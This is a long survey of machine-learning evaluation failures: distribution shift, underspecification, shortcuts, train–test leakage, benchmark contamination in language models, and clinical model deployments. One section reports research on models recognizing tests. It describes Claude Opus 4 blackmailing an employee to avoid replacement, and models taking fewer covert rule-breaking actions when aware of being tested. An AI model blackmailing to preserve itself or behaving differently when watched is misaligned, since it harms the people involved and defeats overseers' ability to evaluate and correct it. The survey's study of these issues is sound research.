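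Leest and colleagues propose using information from the data pipeline, such as a record of which joins failed. They first damage the old labeled data in the same way as the new data, for example by blanking out age for the same share of users. Then they reweight the old data using only features that the fault didn't affect. This method usually gave the best estimates across 15 datasets. When fields went missing in the subscriber data, the method's average error in estimating accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing fields, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

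The conditions favored the method, because Leest and colleagues had introduced the faults themselves and mostly gave it a full list of them. In a simulated twelve-week run on the subscriber data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled from week 7, but Leest and colleagues didn't establish why performance fell.

### Certificates that fail to transfer

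Some systems answer only when they are confident and pass other cases to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates of precision for such systems. Precision here means the share of given answers that are right, and the usual target is 90%. Someone checks a fresh sample of the system's answers and grants the certificate if a system with a true error rate of 10% would be unlikely to make so few mistakes. This is the same kind of argument as Hoeffding's inequality, but it uses exact binomial probabilities. The certificate is valid only for the distribution that the sample came from.

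One experiment tested the effect of a shift on models that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that the assistant has no function for them. When their share rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3% under the old confidence threshold. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision of 86.7% was below the target.

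They also turned a fraction of the confident right answers into wrong ones and left the requests unchanged. The weights carry no information about this change, so only new labels help. At a severity of 5%, recertifying with new labels brought precision back to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%, the system could no longer get a certificate. Regular spot checks were too slow to protect users in the meantime. With 2,000 checked answers, they caught a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

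These results describe a hard case, because changing confident answers is about the worst thing that can happen to a system that relies on confidence. But a new certificate can require many answered examples even without a hostile shift. Certifying fifty groups of requests separately, with an 80% chance of success for each, takes about 450 answered examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

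### New hospitals, regions and users

Researchers can make a simulated shift as severe as they like. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets for studying shifts that occur in practice, assembled with the help of specialists in each field. Some test a model on *domains* missing from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that were in the training data, but count only its result on the group where it does worst. Five of the ten are shown here.

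| Task | Comparison score | Score under shift | What the second score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue images | 93.2% | 70.3% | A hospital not in the training data |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 48.6% | 32.3% | The worst region, in later years |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | 71.9% | 53.8% | The user at the 10th percentile |
| Detecting toxic comments | 92.2% | 56.0% | The worst demographic group |
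| Completing computer code | 75.4% | 67.9% | New code repositories |

In the tumor experiment, the same model classified images from familiar hospitals and from a new one, so harder images at the new hospital could explain part of the 23-point gap. Koh and colleagues ruled this out for the satellite images by testing models with different training data on the same images. A model trained partly on images from the later years reached 48.6% in its worst region, so the test images were not too hard.

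The 18-point gap for reviews is the difference between the model's average performance and its performance for a user it serves badly. Koh and colleagues found that performance varied between users by about the same amount whether or not those users were in the training data. The gap therefore shows how much worse a model can do for some users than it does on average, but it doesn't measure how much performance drops when the model is used for new users.

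Shifts can also interact. In the satellite data, the differences between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A developer who tested for each shift separately would have missed this interaction.

WILDS includes only datasets with large drops in performance, so it can't show how often real shifts lower performance. The paper also describes several datasets that were left out, including records of people whom the New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups and places, but training a model specifically on those groups or places didn't help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the cause was not a shift but noisier records for those groups and places, possibly because of biased policing.

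They also tried three training methods designed to make models robust. One, Group DRO, minimizes the loss on whichever training group currently has the highest loss. It raised accuracy on the worst group of toxic comments from 56% to 70%. On the other datasets, the three methods mostly did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes much worse. At the new hospital, their accuracy was between 59.5% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training.

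### Accuracy on old and new data

Theory gives a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data. A well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, has three terms:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

Here d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models under consideration, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single one of these models can achieve. If a filter has an old error of 2%, and ½d and λ are 15% and 4%, its new error could be anything from 2% to 21%. It can't be below 2% because its old and new errors must add up to at least λ. Unlabeled emails are enough to estimate d, but estimating λ requires labels from the new distribution.

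Experiments have found much more regularity than this bound requires. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and measured their accuracy on old and new data. Plotted against each other on the probit scale, the two accuracies often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The earlier experiments with remade test sets had found the same pattern, but this study included bigger changes in the data.

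| Old data | New data | Variation explained by the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 53.6% |

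Training for longer, using more data from the old distribution or changing the hyperparameters moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the old and new data, but hardly ever off it. The old test score is therefore often enough to pick the best model for the new data. Predicting that model's accuracy on the new data also requires estimating the line, which takes some labeled examples from the new distribution.

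Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, shows with a simple model why such a line can appear. There are two equally common classes, centered at μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, and every measurement has random noise of size σ. If the weights θ of a linear classifier have length 1, its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the center moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

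Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is about 1/√d. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all the classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 80% becomes 72%.

The derivation assumes that the classifier has no information about Δ, which is true if it learned only from the old data. Pretraining on other data can break this assumption. Miller tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 and a remade version of it without further training. These models did not fall on the usual line, and their old and new accuracies were closer together than usual. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the models were more accurate on both test sets but fell on the usual line.

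How well the line fits also depends on how the noise is correlated between pixels. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, the line explained 93%.

The tumor images are a more serious exception. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each design over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, and artificially varying the training images only reduced it.

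The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data have lower accuracy on the new. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels together with *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to cause this. To fit a wrong label, a linear model has to give weight to an irrelevant feature of that example. If the feature is nearly always zero in the old data, the weight does no damage there, but it causes errors once the feature becomes common. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model's error on new data must be large.

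### Models with equal scores

Suppose that in the emails a developer has collected, all spam contains a hyperlink and comes from an unknown sender, while legitimate mail has neither property. One trained filter uses only hyperlinks and another uses only senders, and both have a perfect test score. If colleagues then start to send one another links, the first filter blocks their messages and the second doesn't. The developer's data don't favor either filter, so the random initial weights may determine which one training produces.

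D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. To see how much this matters, they trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
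|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Very bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models differed far more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images barely predicted which would do best on pixelated ones. Two of the models disagreed on 25% of the ordinary images from the classes shared with ObjectNet, and on 51% of the ObjectNet images. Pretraining on 300 million images made a larger network much more accurate, but its accuracy on low-contrast images still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

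These results are compatible with the straight lines, because a spread of a few points hardly shows on a graph where accuracies range from 30% to 95%. The spread still matters to someone choosing between models that all score 76%.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large to be explained by the smaller number of images from the new camera. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras but not for the new one. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Ten versions of it seemed to differ more than chance would explain for one of four skin types (p = 0.03), but with four independent comparisons, there is an 11% chance of getting at least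 one p-value that low by luck.

Koh and colleagues question how common the problem is. On eight of their ten datasets, repeated training runs varied almost as much on familiar data (2.0 points on average) as on new data (2.6 points). They suggest this may be because WILDS provides training data from many domains and a validation set from a different one. If so, using varied data can make a model's performance on new data depend less on chance than using data from a single source.

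### Shortcuts

A model learns a *shortcut* when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings where people want to use the model. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous.

Some invented figures show why a held-out test doesn't catch this. Suppose that, on images from one hospital, a model that uses only the ink is right 95% of the time, and one that uses only the appearance of the lesion is right 90% of the time. The first model will do better on held-out images from that hospital. But in a clinic that uses the model before any doctor has examined the patient, there is no ink. The first model then classifies every lesion as harmless and misses every cancer, while the second is still right 90% of the time.

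A larger test set from the same hospital would lead to the same wrong choice. Images from a second hospital would help if its staff marked lesions at random, because classifying by the ink would be correct only 50% of the time there. Over equal numbers of images from both hospitals, classifying by the ink would be 72.5% accurate, compared with 90% for classifying by the lesion itself.

Retraining with another random seed wouldn't fix the ink problem, because the ink improves predictions on the training distribution. The marks may reflect things the surgeon knew that aren't visible in the picture. In other cases a shortcut is one of several equally good solutions, so some runs learn it and others don't. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on gender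 stereotypes, for example when working out whom a pronoun refers to. In such cases developers can look for a run that avoids the shortcut without losing test accuracy.

To find such a run they need *stress tests*, which check behavior that an ordinary test set doesn't measure. Some compare accuracy between groups, and some use data from a new source. Others change one input detail that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing "he" with "she", and check whether the output changes.

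### Language models that recognize tests

A stress test can predict behavior in use only if the model doesn't respond to signs that it is being tested. Test prompts for language models often contain such signs, for example a multiple-choice format, an invented company or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave. If a model can always tell tests from real use, the test data contain no examples of real use, and the argument about Welsh emails applies. Two models could behave the same on every test prompt and differently on every real one. Their scores would accurately measure behavior on tests, but we couldn't use them to tell the models apart, however many test prompts we added.

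In 2025, language models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, but far from perfectly. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, meaning it rated a random test item above a random real one 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

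These models had been asked to identify tests, and they might not do so unprompted. Unprompted remarks are some evidence that models do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model's output mentioned a suspected test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety audit. That figure could understate how often the model recognized a test, since its output need not mention everything that influences its answer. The figure also depends on how artificial the audit's scenarios were, so it isn't a rate for tests in general.

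A model's behavior can differ greatly depending on whether it says it believes a situation is real or a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. They told it to consider first whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

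This comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, and reasoning that leads to blackmail may also make the model more likely to call the situation real. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and that its absence made them more frequent. Some of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. How much is unknown, because models may also recognize the tests that would measure it.

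All these figures are for models from 2025. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from recorded conversations with real users. This works best for common situations, because there may be few records of rare and dangerous ones. Developers then have to invent scenarios, which are the easiest kind for models to recognize.

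## Surveys of leakage between training and test data

Leakage between training and test data makes a test score wrong even for the distribution the test set came from, whereas a later shift in the data leaves the score right for that distribution. Leakage can happen without anyone tuning a model on the test set.

### How a test set stops being held out

Duplicates are the simplest case of leakage. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 have duplicates in its training set. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that performance fell by up to 14% in relative terms once researchers removed the duplicates.

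A random split can also put records from one person in both sets. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The study's claim was about new patients, but its test set included patients whose other images were in the training set. This mistake tends to make a score too high, whereas clustered examples within a test set only make it less certain.

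Preprocessing leaks information if it happens before the split. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a researcher balances the data by repeating each ill patient's record until it appears 19 times. If the researcher then moves a random fifth of the records to the test set, nearly every ill patient in the test set also has a copy of their record in the training set.

Choosing features before the split is a subtler version of this error. If the diagnoses of 50 patients and 10,000 features are all coin flips, the feature that agrees best with the diagnoses will typically match about 38 of the 50. A researcher who picks that feature using all 50 patients, and only then sets some aside for testing, will measure an accuracy of about 76% on average, although its accuracy on new patients is 50%.

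Some features encode the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. Patients take these drugs only after a diagnosis, so this feature wouldn't help a doctor identify undiagnosed patients.

Random splits also fail for data ordered in time. Suppose someone forecasts a river's level and assigns days to the training and test sets at random. For a Tuesday in the test set, the training set will often contain both Monday and Wednesday, so the model can guess a level in between, even though a real forecaster wouldn't have Wednesday's level yet.

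### Errors in 648 papers

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for such errors in research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They couldn't search systematically because each field has its own names for the errors, so they collected reviews in which specialists had documented errors in their own field. In 2023 they had 22 reviews, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By its May 2024 update, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers, with leakage documented in every review.

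| Field (year of review) | Papers examined | Papers with errors | Errors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (2023) | 171 | 156 | Features that encode the outcome, wrong time order |
| Computer security (2022) | 30 | 22 | No separate test set, preprocessing before the split |
| Clinical epidemiology (2019) | 71 | 48 | Choosing features before the split |
| Neuropsychiatry (2020) | 100 | 53 | No separate test set |
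| Software engineering (2018) | 58 | 11 | Wrong time order |
| Neuroimaging (2021) | 122 | 18 | Dependence between training and test examples |

Fourteen of the 41 reviews list the most basic error, having no separate test set. Eleven list dependence between training and test examples. Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set from the wrong population as leakage, though other researchers would call this a distribution shift. For example, one study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

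Twenty of the reviews give the number of papers examined. Together they cover 1,014 papers and report errors in 560, or 55%. This percentage is not an estimate of the error rate in science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors, and the review of law papers alone contributes 156 of the 560. Most reviewers also read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some errors. The selection of reviews raises the percentage and the missed errors lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

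In their AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the count of about 650 affected papers is a "vast underestimate". It almost certainly is, because nobody has re-examined most of the literature. They add that systematic checks often find leakage in a majority of the sampled studies, as 11 of the 20 reviews did. The surveys establish that these errors are common in many fields and what form they take, but not how common they are in work that nobody has checked.

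The surveys can't show which fields have the most leakage. Most of the fields on Kapoor and Narayanan's list are medical, and they suspect that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work. Even prominent papers can go unchecked for years. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an oncology paper published in *Nature* in 2020 had over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage in 2023.

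### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analyzed research on civil war prediction in detail, because counting errors doesn't show how much they changed the results. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search, 12 of which focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data.

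Four of the twelve papers contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models. Three had problems with *imputation*, which means filling in missing values. One imputed the training and test data together, and the other two reused a dataset with values already filled in. If the imputation draws on the outcome, the filled-in values can reveal whether a war broke out. The fourth paper used features that were proxies for the outcome.

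After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in area under the ROC curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had affected both kinds of model, but it had helped the complex ones more because they pick up spurious patterns more easily.

None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers, which is good evidence that reviewers who only read a paper miss leakage. Four in twelve may not be the error rate for the whole field, however, because researchers who share their code may be more careful than those who don't.

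Nine of the twelve papers also compared models without measuring uncertainty. One paper that had no leakage reported an area under the curve of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to show that the paper's model was better than its rivals.

### Evaluation failures within machine learning

Machine learning researchers make similar mistakes on their own benchmarks. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticize evaluations in areas such as computer vision, translation and recommender systems. They separated failures of *internal validity*, where a comparison is wrong even on the benchmark itself, from failures of *external validity*, where the result doesn't carry over to related problems.

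Besides leakage, internal failures include weak baselines and inconsistent scoring. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed through 2019. In translation, undocumented choices in computing the standard BLEU score can change it by 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 points apart.

As in the blood-pressure drug example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs relied on a sign of treatment, in this case chest drains. When researchers excluded images with drains, performance on the clinically relevant cases fell by over 20%.

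Because the 107 papers were critiques, they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Liao and colleagues also took one random sample of 103 benchmark papers from four major conferences. More than 65% of these papers tested on three datasets or fewer, which leaves little evidence about external validity.

### Detecting contamination in language models

Language models train on much of the public web, where people also post benchmarks and their answers. If auditors have the training text, they can search it for test items. A common rule, which GPT-3's developers used, counts a test item as a match if it shares a sequence of 13 words with the training text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied this rule to twelve tasks. In nine, under 0.3% of the items matched. In the other three, the matches came from reading passages, and there was no sign that answers had leaked.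 The rule can therefore flag harmless overlap, and it misses paraphrased or translated test items.

Most developers don't release their training text, so outsiders have to look for leakage by testing the model. Unusually low log loss on a benchmark is one sign of memorization, but some text is just easy to predict. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's next-token guesses with and without similar passages from the same dataset in its context. The added passages help the model guess new text, but on memorized text they more often turn a correct guess into a wrong one. In one patent that a model had trained on, the passages corrected 2 guesses and made 11 correct ones wrong, while in a new patent they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

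Lau and colleagues tried this method on 11 models with known training data. It separated seen from unseen datasets with an area under the curve of 0.95, against 0.59 for log loss. But all the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so differences between older and newer text may have helped. The method also applies to whole datasets, and tests for single items do little better than chance on ordinary pretraining data.

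Finding contamination doesn't show how much it raised a score. Singh (2026) measured this in *LeakScale* using 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and no clue to the right one. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, so paraphrasing an old test doesn't make it clean. But Singh applied the fine-tuning at only 28% to 44% of full strength, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to real benchmarks.

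### Fresh and modified tests

Another approach is to write new questions like the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Several model families scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points, but many of the leading models showed little difference. As with the remade ImageNet, this comparison is reliable only to the extent that the new problems are as difficult as the old ones.

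*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a larger effect for coding agents. After slight changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks, the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be harder, and no model without prior exposure to the originals was available for comparison.

### Audits and withdrawn benchmarks

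SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the tests rejected correct solutions.

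Contamination raises scores more when tests are flawed, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter.

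OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. The audit proves that contamination occurred, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised scores, because OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each model had memorized.

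OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted that advice in July 2026 because of faulty tasks, not contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The benchmark also had a leakage problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

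*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides the most direct evidence of contamination. It covers 20 benchmarks and four *base models* (models before fine-tuning). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep generating text after its answer. Some models reproduced other test questions with their answers. The study counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the benchmark.

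Of the four models, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash recited the most test items. When the researchers recalculated the scores with no credit for leaked items, its average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 1.5 points. Dividing ERNIE's recalculated score by the share of items it did not recite gives its accuracy on those items.

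| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score without credit for recited items | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it didn't recite. Either it could have answered most of the recited items without having seen them, or it had seen the others too. In the first case, the recalculated scores are far too harsh. The second is also plausible, because the matching rule misses some exposure. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked, presumably because its reference solutions are different. The recitations prove that test items were in the training data, but the recalculated ranking doesn't reliably show which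 model is better.

The same researchers looked for knowledge of hidden tests in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one example, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, and it gave the vocal ranges that a music task's tests check. This is weaker evidence of leakage than a recited answer, because a model could guess standard vocal ranges from music theory.

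### Training on the test task

Hardt is concerned that some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task in a test, which can happen even if none of them has seen the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

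They then applied Hardt's remedy and fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from chance. To check the explanation, they fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. The two groups differed by 9 and 22 points, and these gaps disappeared once both groups had the same further training.

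The newer models probably led because they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general, not because they had memorized test items. In a further experiment on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage when researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it. They were well ahead when the same questions appeared in MMLU's format, with the options listed. Memorized answers should have given them an advantage in both formats.

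Fine-tuning can also make rankings on related benchmarks agree more closely. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieved this for two sets of math problems without a separate training set, using one example and then reinforcement learning on the test questions. Comparing models after equal preparation suits a researcher who wants to know which pretraining method works better, or a developer who will fine-tune the model anyway. But someone who will use a model as it comes benefits from whatever practice it has already had, and needs the unadjusted score.

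## What happened to models in real use

Some of the best-documented checks on models in everyday use come from hospitals and clinics, where later records or specialists' diagnoses show which predictions were right.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. 12% of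 its alerts were right, and it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh traces the discrepancy to the training labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted, when an alert is of little use. Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the two teams measured different things. Epic's labels rested on the failed assumption that predicting billed sepsis amounts to predicting sepsis doctors have not yet noticed.

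Results from one hospital system don't show how well the sepsis model worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

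Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each health system trains it further on its own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just switched to the new version (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The team set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

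| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the AUC did not drop much in real use. The first version, running in the background, did worse at every site. But at least 74% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

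The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% overall.

The AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis and on which patients are included. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The same scores had AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and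 the model could easily rank most of them below the sepsis patients.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems in a simulated screening task, not a deployment. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

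The network had an advantage on the combined test set because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. About nine in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while four in five images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), mentions as one clue that the metal markers showing left and right often looked different at each site.

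The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images when each set was scored separately, so its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than its results within either training hospital. The combined score was misleading because the network could raise it by telling the hospitals apart, an ability that doesn't help a doctor whose patients all come from one hospital. The Indiana figure is also uncertain (0.745 to 0.885), since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

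To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or about ten times as common at one of them. The imbalance raised the AUC on held-out images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Because the researchers changed the imbalance themselves, this result is stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815.

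Training and testing at one hospital may not avoid the problem. The earlier version points out that intensive-care patients and outpatients may have their X-rays taken on different scanners, so a network could learn to recognize the scanner. Networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other. The AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the one trained at NIH.

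### Eye screening in Thailand and India

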